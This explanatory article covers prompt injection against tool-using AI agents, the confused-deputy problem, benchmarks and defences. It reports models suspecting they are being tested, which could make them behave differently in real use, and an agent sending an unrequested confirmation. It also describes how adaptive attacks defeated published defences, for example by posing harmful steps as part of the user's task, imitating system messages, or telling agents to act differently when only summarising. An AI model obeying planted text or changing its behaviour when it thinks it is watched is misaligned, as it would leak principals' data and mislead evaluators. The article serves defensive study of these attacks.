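# Prompt injection and the confused deputy: how AI agents are led across security boundaries, and why data labels are hard to enforce on them

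## Agents, tools and trust boundaries

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. Sometimes the attacker types it into the chat window. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in an email, web page or file that the victim's software opens during ordinary work. If the software can only produce text, the usual harm is a bad answer. An AI agent can also send mail, open files and move money, so an injected instruction can make it do these things with the permissions of the person it works for. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is misled into using its authority for the wrong party.

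Some defences label each piece of data with where it came from or who may see it, and check the labels before any data leaves the system. Engineers have long tracked data through conventional programs this way. Tracking it through a language model is harder, because the model may paraphrase what it reads or use it without repeating it, and the output carries no record of which data influenced it.

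### The agent loop

Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that searches a mailbox or opens a file. A programmer describes its name, purpose and arguments to the model in writing.

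The model only reads and writes text. It reads the context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. It writes either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. A separate program takes the tool call, runs the function, and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the tool call and the function's output. This loop repeats until the model produces an answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the customer's program usually receives information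 about the calls only afterwards.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, write the same loop as a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Each step is a triple ⟨tool, arguments, result⟩, and the context at step i contains everything before it, including the model's own reasoning. Text accumulates, so a sentence that arrived in an email at step 1 is still in the context when the model chooses a recipient at step 3. The model's output reaches the outside world through the tool call, and labelling defences do their checking there because an ordinary program has to execute the call and can refuse.

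Cai and colleagues call a tool a source if its output may contain text an attacker controls, and a sink if calling it may have a security-relevant effect. For example, a tool that reads mail is a source, and one that sends mail is a sink. If secrecy is also a goal, tools that return private data count as sources too.

### Principals, boundaries and the attacker

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an action is taken. An office assistant's principals are the user and the user's employer. A supplier who writes to the company with a request is not a principal. A trust boundary is a line between parties or systems that data or commands should cross only under a stated rule. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) places this boundary between the agent and the data it reads, and treats the user, the model and the program that runs the tools as trusted. A chatbot's operator,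 who expects trouble from users, would more naturally draw it around the whole system, with the model inside and the user outside.

When something crosses a trust boundary, both confidentiality and integrity are at stake. Confidentiality concerns who may learn a piece of data, and integrity concerns who may have influenced the data or an action. The two vary independently. A supplier's public price list is not secret, but an agent still should not follow instructions in it, while a company's own ledger is secret and should be reliable. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) define the assets to protect as the integrity of actions with consequences, such as payments and sent mail, and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach.

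They sort text strictly into trusted and untrusted. The system prompt and the user's own typing count as trusted, or high-integrity. Everything else is untrusted, including retrieved documents, file contents, email, the output of other agents and the agent's own stored memory. They concede that even the user's typing is doubtful, because someone can trick a user into pasting in a stranger's text.

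The usual attacker can write to at least one place the agent will read, but controls neither the model's weights nor the software around it. In practice, this is anyone who can send an email, publish a web page or add an entry to a shared database. According to Ma and colleagues, the attacker wants the agent either to call a tool the user never asked for or to call a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose.

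Researchers disagree about how much the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows neither the user's request nor which defence is running, and learns only whether an attempt worked. Narisetty and colleagues assume the attacker knows the full design, including the defence. Full knowledge is the traditional assumption in security and the better one for judging a defence, because a design that works only while outsiders are ignorant of it may not work for long. Ma and colleagues' assumption is closer to the position of a stranger with an email account.

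### A supplier's message, and a summary for Dana

Suppose an office assistant has three tools, which let it read the user's mail, read a private finance folder, and send email. The user asks it to summarise a supplier's latest message and send the summary, together with the current order total, to a colleague named Dana. The total is in the finance folder, and the company keeps it from outsiders, including suppliers. The supplier's message contains a planted request to send the total to an outside address as well. What follows is the same whether the request was planted by the supplier or by someone who had broken into the supplier's mailbox.

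| Item | Who wrote it (integrity) | Who may see it (confidentiality) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user: trusted | The company |
| The supplier's message, planted request included | An outsider: untrusted | The company and the supplier |
| The order total | Finance staff: trusted | The user and Dana, nobody outside |
| Dana's address | The user: trusted | Not secret |
| The outside address | The supplier's message: untrusted | Not secret |

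(On Narisetty and colleagues' strict rule the order total would count as untrusted too, because it comes out of a file. The example assumes that only finance staff can write to the folder.)

When all goes well, the assistant reads the message, opens the folder and sends one email to Dana. When the attack works, it also sends a second email. The supplier's text crosses one boundary when it reaches the assistant, which is harmless by itself, since the user asked the assistant to read it. The damage occurs when that text determines who receives an email, and the order total crosses a second boundary, from the company to the outside. A defence has to prevent this second crossing.

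The assistant is allowed to read the folder and send mail, so no access check fails. An administrator could not fix the problem by removing a tool, because the legitimate task needs all three. The legitimate and malicious emails go through the same function and may contain the same figure. The important difference is where the recipient's address came from.

The user may never notice. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which an attack typically had to cause the harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's final reply. In one scenario similar to the Dana case, a user asks for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message gets the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. In the Dana case, the assistant could accurately report that it had sent her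 the summary.

Some requests are easier to attack than this one. Here the user has named the action and the recipient, so only the wording of the summary depends on the supplier's text. Ma and colleagues found attacks much more successful when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever the content asks, as in "deal with the supplier's message". People often delegate this way.

### Measuring a defence

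*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become the common benchmark for prompt injection against AI agents. It simulates four settings: an office suite (mail, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. A user task is a request such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting a security code sent to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task from the same setting, which gives 40 × 6 cases in the office suite, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking, for a total of 629 security cases from 97 user tasks.

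Later papers often give a larger total. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1. The increase is entirely in the office suite, which went from 240 cases to 560. Some of the new goals involve mass theft of data. These come from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government version of the benchmark, and have since been added to the main version.

The attack text goes into slots in the simulated data where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The agent then works through the task, and its tool calls change the simulated mailbox or bank account. Two short programs inspect the result, one to check whether the agent completed the user's task and the other to check whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt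 Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives an example similar to the Dana one, in which the user wants unread mail summarised and forwarded to a team lead, and the attacker wants calendar entries sent to an outside server.

Two measures come out of this:

- attack success rate = cases in which the attacker's goal is met ÷ all security cases
- utility = user tasks completed ÷ user tasks attempted

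Researchers measure utility twice, once with no attack and once with the planted text in place. In the same run, Dana may get her summary and the outsider may get the total, and papers differ on how to score this. Debenedetti and colleagues do not count a run toward utility under attack if it has adversarial side effects, whereas *SecOPD* allows both the user and the attacker to succeed in the same run.

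The two numbers need to be read together. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Incompetence also lowers the rate. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as often as at the user's. Averages also hide large differences between attacks. Against GPT-4o, then the main test model, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while one attack goal in the travel setting, which required two unrelated harmful actions, was never achieved.

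The most effective of the simple defences in that first paper had the model pick its tools before reading any outside text, which cut attack success to 7.5%. This works when the user's task only requires reading data and the attack requires sending it. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, so the defence can't prevent it. The office assistant has the same problem.

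AgentDojo also overstates how well some defences work. *AgentDyn* (2026) points out that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, and that the outside text rarely contains instructions worth following. A defence can therefore score well by ignoring every instruction in that text, but in a real office some of those instructions would be legitimate, such as a supplier's request to quote the new order number. The automatic checks also miss some attacks. An audit in *The Same Zero* (2026) found 11 that had succeeded at the level of tool calls but that the official checks had not caught.

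The larger problem is that defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. A fixed attack is written in advance and replayed unchanged, while an adaptive attack is revised in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, attack success against two defences that rely on how the prompt is worded rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. Newer models show the same gap. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests agents that browse the web, allowed up to 64 attempts per task. Across seven models, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adapted ones succeeded on 30.66% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 95.41%.

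Tailoring an attack to a defence does not always make it more successful. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against written rules, and found that fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, while an attack they had tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used a single small model and a single attack template, and they present the result as one data point. It is still a reason not to assume that every kind of defence fails the way the prompt-based ones did.

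Repeating an attack can make it more likely to succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes repeating attacks on five goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the attacks must work often for some goals and rarely for others. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes much lower success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 5, at 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

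Any such percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and all 13 models were successfully attacked at least once. These rates are lower than AgentDojo's, but they are shares of all the roughly 272,000 attempts made by 464 people, many of which were trial runs. The contestants could also see the whole conversation before writing their text, an advantage the supplier would lack.

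## How text an agent reads becomes an instruction it follows

In the Dana example, the planted request works only if the assistant treats a sentence from the supplier as if the user had typed it. The assistant could tell the two apart, because the supplier's sentence arrives as output from the mail tool. But the way a language model processes text doesn't force it to give that sentence less authority.

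### One stream of tokens

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. Before each call to the model, a program joins everything in the context into a single sequence, adding markers that show where each message begins and whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. These markers are tokens too. The model computes its next token from the whole sequence, so any earlier token can affect the result.

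Developers train models to respond to these markers. A trained model will usually carry out a request that follows a user marker and treat text that follows a tool marker as material to work on. This behavior is learned and can fail. A computer's processor, by contrast, can mark a region of memory as not executable and then block anything in it from running. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* that all modern processors have this feature and that language models have no counterpart to it.

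Databases once had a similar weakness. A website would build a database command by pasting a visitor's input into the text of the command, and a visitor who typed database syntax could change what the command did. Engineers fixed this problem, known as SQL injection, with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command first and then add the visitor's input as a value that the database never interprets as a command. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this fix does not carry over to prompts because ordinary language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar argument. The office assistant also has to understand the supplier's message to summarise it, so its developers can't keep the message away from the model.

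Prompt injection has been compared with SQL injection since it was named. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted some examples. In the first example, the prompt asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French, and the text contained an instruction to write something else instead. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

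Goodside's text was in the prompt itself. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form of prompt injection and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real ones, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The paper also noted that an attacker could reach users remotely because these applications could call other services.

An agent can act on a request in text it reads even when there is no attacker. Zverev and colleagues set up a small model, Phi-3, as a mail assistant, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it only to summarise some of them. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked for a confirmation, and the model issued a call to send one.

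### Measuring the separation

To put a number on this, Zverev and colleagues treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then take a short extra request x, the probe, and compare the model's output when the probe is in the instructions with its output when the probe is in the data:

sep(g) = average over (s, d, x) of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D is any measure of how different two distributions of outputs are. A model that joined its two inputs into one would behave identically in both cases and score zero, while a model that never followed instructions in its data would behave very differently and score high.

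Nobody can compute this directly because the set of possible outputs is too large, so the researchers chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear by accident. In one case, the instruction is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of analysing it. The practical score is the fraction of cases where the model does not answer the probe when it is in the data, out of all the cases where the model answers it when it is in the instructions.

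On 9,160 such cases, nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B), so even the best answered more than a quarter of the probes it should have ignored. Stronger models did not do better. GPT-4 scored lower (20.8%) than the older GPT-3.5 (56.6%), possibly because a more capable model can do both tasks at once.

The researchers then tried to improve the scores. The table gives averages for the seven open models. The last column is the share of probes a model answered when the probes were placed in the instructions, where it should answer them.

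| Method | Separation score | Probes answered when they should be |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training taught the models to ignore probes in the data, but it also made them worse at following legitimate instructions. The share of legitimate probes that Llama-2 answered fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. GPT-4 did much better with a good prompt, reaching 95.3% separation with no such loss. It still answered a probe in the data in roughly 400 cases, despite an explicit warning. GPT-4 had helped write the test cases, which may have inflated its score.

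The test has weaknesses, some of which its designers point out. It puts instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, but developers train models to obey user messages, so the first row partly measures correct behaviour. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the probes are harmless questions that a cooperative assistant might reasonably answer. The trade-off under further training still holds despite these objections, because those models had been explicitly trained to make the distinction. Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would need a different architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) tries this by building the separation into the model, and measures the result on the same 9,160 cases.

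### Defences in the input and in the model

Most defences of this kind leave the single stream in place and try to make the learned distinction stronger.

Spotlighting changes only the input. A program marks the untrusted text, for example by surrounding it with special characters, scattering a marker through it or encoding it. The system prompt contains instructions for how the model should treat the marked text. The supplier's message would reach the assistant tagged as outside material. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting together with hardened system prompts and a detection product called Prompt Shields. Prompt sandwiching, an even simpler method, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads the request last.

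To build an instruction hierarchy into a model's weights, developers train the model on conflicts between messages of different rank. It learns to prefer the system prompt over the user and the user over tool output, but existing attacks often overcome this preference. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini in which ready-made attacks, with no adaptation, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means that every attack succeeds.

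In StruQ, a program puts the instruction and the data into separate blocks with reserved delimiters, and developers train the model to follow only instructions in the instruction block. SecAlign keeps this arrangement but trains on pairs of answers to the same injected input, making the answer that ignores the injection more likely than the one that obeys it. Both resemble a parameterized query in that the program can guarantee that the supplier's message ends up in the data block, but the model may still follow instructions it finds there.

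An injection classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads incoming text and flags anything that looks like an attack, which a program then withholds. A company can add one to an existing agent without retraining anything. But the classifier judges text largely out of context. If it is strict enough to catch every planted request, it would probably also stop the supplier's honest request to quote the new order number, since that is also an instruction in an email. Good scores on standard tests can also mislead. Narisetty and colleagues mention that one detector, Attention Tracker, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on a different one, and all of them once the attacker inserted some separator tokens.

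Two further defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a neutral request to summarise the tool outputs. A tool call made in both runs probably came from the tool outputs and not from the user. In the Dana case, the email to the outside address would appear in both runs and the email to Dana only in the first.

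These measures can reduce ordinary attacks considerably, though unevenly. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents with command-line access, hiding attacks in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of cases on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. On a subset of especially effective attacks, chat-safety classifiers still let about 44% succeed. Stronger warnings in the prompt cut success from 58.2% to 14.3%, but for some models they also interfered with the user's task. Every model explicitly refused in 1.0% of runs or fewer, so users could seldom rely on the agent to tell them something was wrong.

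### When the attacker adapts

The attacks in such a benchmark are fixed. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead attacked each defence with a method chosen to suit it. In every method, the attacker repeatedly proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system and uses the most promising to produce the next batch.

They ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help, were the least reliable. In reinforcement learning, a second model writes the attacks and is trained on how well they work. Search methods keep a population of attack texts and have a language model write variations on the better ones. The fourth method was an online competition with more than 500 people.

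Ten of the twelve defences concern prompt injection. (The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get forbidden output, and adaptive attacks succeeded against both at least 96% of the time.)

| Defence | What it adds or changes | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks in the input | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | A second copy of the user's request | Above 95% |
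| StruQ | Delimited blocks and model weights | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Model weights | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test of the incoming text | Every case tested |
| MELON | A second run of the agent | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

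The successful attack texts show why the defences failed. One effective attack on sandwiching presented the harmful step as necessary for finishing the user's task, so repeating the task gave the agent no reason to refuse. Text that imitated system messages worked against StruQ even though it sat in the data block. Texts that got past the classifiers often looked like routine office policy. Attackers who knew how MELON worked instructed the agent to behave differently when it was only summarising, so the two runs no longer matched.

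People were better at this than the automated methods. On a selected set of scenarios, the search method succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The supplier in the Dana example has fewer advantages than these attackers had. Nasr and colleagues chose not to tightly limit the attackers' computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacker could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone sending email to a company sees much less, perhaps only whether the order total arrives. The figures also come from different tests, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best defence in the table. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But they object to treating a low score against old attacks as evidence of security. They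 think the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and report that they couldn't.

### What developers report

Some developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic's are unusually detailed. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reports tests with Shade, an adaptive attacker from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human input. VentureBeat reports comparable figures from the Opus 4.6 card, and another VentureBeat article covers Opus 4.8. All rates below are for models without additional safeguards.

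| Model | Setting | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Coding, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Computer use, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with thinking on | 7.03% | not given |

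In tests of computer use, where the agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5, but three months later attacks succeeded against its successor in most scenarios. The newer model may have been weaker at this task, or the attacks may have been stronger, since Anthropic said after Opus 4.5's perfect score that it would develop stronger ones for this test. An attack success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, so a rate of zero can change when either one does.

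The computer-use test also seems to have been small. The published rates for 200 attempts (14.3%, 28.6%, 57.1%, 78.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%) are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 scenarios. That would explain why Sonnet 4.5 did worse with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), since the difference would be a single scenario.

By July 2026, Anthropic was using a different benchmark. TechFeed, a news aggregator, reports that it has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had nearly perfect scores. Schneier on Security quotes the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%,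 only slightly better than GPT-5.5's 20.8%.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that indirect prompt injection is harder to defend against than the direct form. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks typed into the chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

Browser agents show the largest reported improvement. VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 in a browser before safeguards, in a test with 129 web environments. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at a 95% confidence level.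 They are not a random sample, and attackers look for situations that a test left out.

Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test could resist a planted request in an evaluation but follow it in a real inbox. The reported finding doesn't establish that this happens.

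### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for this from Gray Swan's older benchmark, which used attacks already known to work on several models. Against Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. (Narisetty and colleagues attribute these numbers to the Shade coding test, but Anthropic's card gives much lower ones for that test, as in the table above.)

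If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ:

- for 10 attempts, 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%
- for 100 attempts, 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The reported figures are lower, especially the second. As in CAISI's repeated tests, this is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

A rough model with two kinds of scenario fits well. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of scenarios, and in the other 63% each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5% ≈ 4.7%. For ten attempts the model gives about 34%, and for a hundred about 63%, almost exactly as reported. This doesn't prove that the remaining 37% are safe. If attacks on them worked once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred tries would rarely reveal it. Later attempts may also resemble earlier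 ones, which would similarly slow the rise in the success rate.

The average is a poor guide to the risk for the company in the Dana example, which can't easily tell whether summarising supplier mail is one of the resistant tasks or one of the vulnerable ones. If it is resistant, the supplier could write every day for months without success. If it is vulnerable, each email has a higher chance of success than the average, and an attack is almost certain to succeed within a hundred emails.

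The newer figures show a weaker version of the same pattern. If attempts were independent, Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt would rise to about 3.0% after 15 attempts, compared with the reported 2.0%. But attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card points out that text planted on a public page can affect any agent that reads it. If 10,000 assistants read such a page and 0.2% complied, the attacker would succeed 20 times with the same text.

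### Is training closing the gap?

There is good evidence that training helps models resist prompt injection. With the same attacker and coding test, the attack success rate for one attempt fell from 17.7% for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.3% for Opus 4.5. Opus 5 more than halved Opus 4.8's rate on a shared benchmark. OpenAI's result barely changed between two model generations, which suggests that more capable models are not automatically more resistant. This fits Zverev and colleagues' view that scale alone would not solve the problem. If other developers could match Anthropic's results, many attacks that work today would no longer be worth the effort.

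It is harder to infer a guarantee from these rates. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic warns in its Opus 4.5 card that determined attackers with enough time will probably succeed more often than its figures show. Narisetty and colleagues accept that defences inside the model stop many attacks, and claim only that no amount of training can guarantee a refusal while the model lacks a reliable boundary between instructions and data. Opus 5's results don't refute this, because we would expect a very low failure rate on known attacks whether a model had such a boundary or had only learned a very good approximation of one.

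How much the difference matters depends on what the agent can do. A failure rate of 0.2% is probably acceptable for an assistant that only summarises public web pages. But the office assistant can open the finance folder and send mail, so a supplier who wants the order total needs to succeed only once.

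## How an attacker borrows the agent's authority

When the office assistant mails the order total to an outsider, it acts within its permissions. Security engineers knew of this kind of failure long before language models, from ordinary programs that ran exactly as written.

### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named the problem with a story from about eleven years earlier, which he calls "nearly true" because he changed some minor details. It took place at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. A system directory called SYSX held a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Customers could run the compiler and could also name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in another file in SYSX.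 To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, its home directory.

The billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

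Every component worked as its designers intended. The customer supplied the file name, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to that file, which it could. The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program does, no matter who prompted the action. The engineers had meant the licence for the statistics file, but it covered everything the compiler wrote in SYSX.

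Hardy considers several fixes in the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse files in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the code was written. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another was added. The code was correct when the programmer wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the licence.

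Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify whether a request used its own licence or the customer's authority. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would now fail. This solved the immediate problem, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and it wasn't obvious how to extend the method to permissions other than file access.

### References that carry permission

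Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability to the output file instead of a file name, and the compiler uses that capability to write debugging output. The compiler has a separate capability to the statistics file. A customer without a capability to the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it, because the compiler no longer has a general licence to write files.

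The same idea would help the office assistant. Suppose its developer removes the general email tool and turns the user's request into three references, which let the assistant read the supplier's message, read the order total and send mail to Dana. The planted request contains an outside address, but the address doesn't give the assistant a reference for sending anything there, so the attack fails even if the model is completely fooled.

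But suppose the user also wants the assistant to thank the supplier, so it needs a reference for writing to the supplier as well. The attacker can then use the planted request to ask for the order total in the thank-you note. Both references are legitimate, and the model chooses what to send through each. In the compiler, a programmer had made this choice in advance. One piece of code wrote statistics, another wrote debugging output, and no customer could swap their destinations. The agent chooses while it runs, after reading text the attacker may have written. Capabilities therefore limit whom the attacker can reach, but not what the model sends them.

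*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit. Its monitor gives each agent a grant that lists the agent's purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may use. An agent that delegates work can pass on only authority it already has. A monitor that decides from attributes like these and ignores the content and amount of the data cannot distinguish a harmless post from one containing a secret. If it lets an agent make the harmless post to a destination outsiders can read, it must also let the agent post the secret there.

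The proof nearly restates its assumptions, and an important one is that both posts carry the same labels. This held in the researchers' adaptive tests, where the untrusted agent declared its own labels and could leave one out. A monitor that could itself reliably label the order total could keep the total out of the thank-you note while still allowing the note.

### Why the office assistant's checks pass

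With its original tools, the assistant sends two emails in a successful attack. The usual checks give the same answers for both.

| Question | Email to Dana | Email to the outside address |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant's credential genuine? | Yes | Yes |
| May the assistant send mail? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it working in this user's session? | Yes | Yes |
| May this user see the order total? | Yes | Yes |
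| Did the user ask for this message? | Yes | No |

An ordinary access system covers only the first four questions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain the gap by separating two kinds of record. One shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other shows where content came from and where it can go. A mailbox belongs in both because the agent needs permission to open it and strangers write its contents. The researchers argue that a system should consult both records at every tool call.

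Stronger proof of identity doesn't help here. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, argues that several new identity frameworks for agents establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it. Kale suggests that software outside the model sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for. The tool would then refuse any other operation, which would block an attack that turns a request for a summary into a password reset. In the Dana case, both emails are the same operation, so the signed record would also have to include the recipient.

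Common software for building agents leaves authorization checks to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has. By default, none of them checks the values the model fills in, such as an account number or an amount, against a policy before running the tool. They may check an account number's format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check.

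To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic set up a simulated payment system and a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker. LangChain's default code ran the call, but an added gate called ScopeGate refused it because the attacker's account wasn't on a list the operator had written. Another model then tried to get around the gate over 40 rounds, using the reasons the gate gave for each refusal. None of its 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded. The audit covers particular versions and their defaults. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that any of the products has a vulnerability, since developers can add a gate themselves.

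The missing check matters more for cheaper models. In a related sandbox test of 27 models, the cost-optimised ones attempted the unauthorised call 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the flagship models. These rates measure how often a safeguard outside the model would have to block the call.

### A limit in the prompt and a limit in the tool

Quarkslab, a security company, built a deliberately weak medical assistant to show where such a check belongs. A fictional patient, John Doe, logs in and asks the assistant about his medical history. The assistant has a tool that returns the patient records for any patient number it receives.

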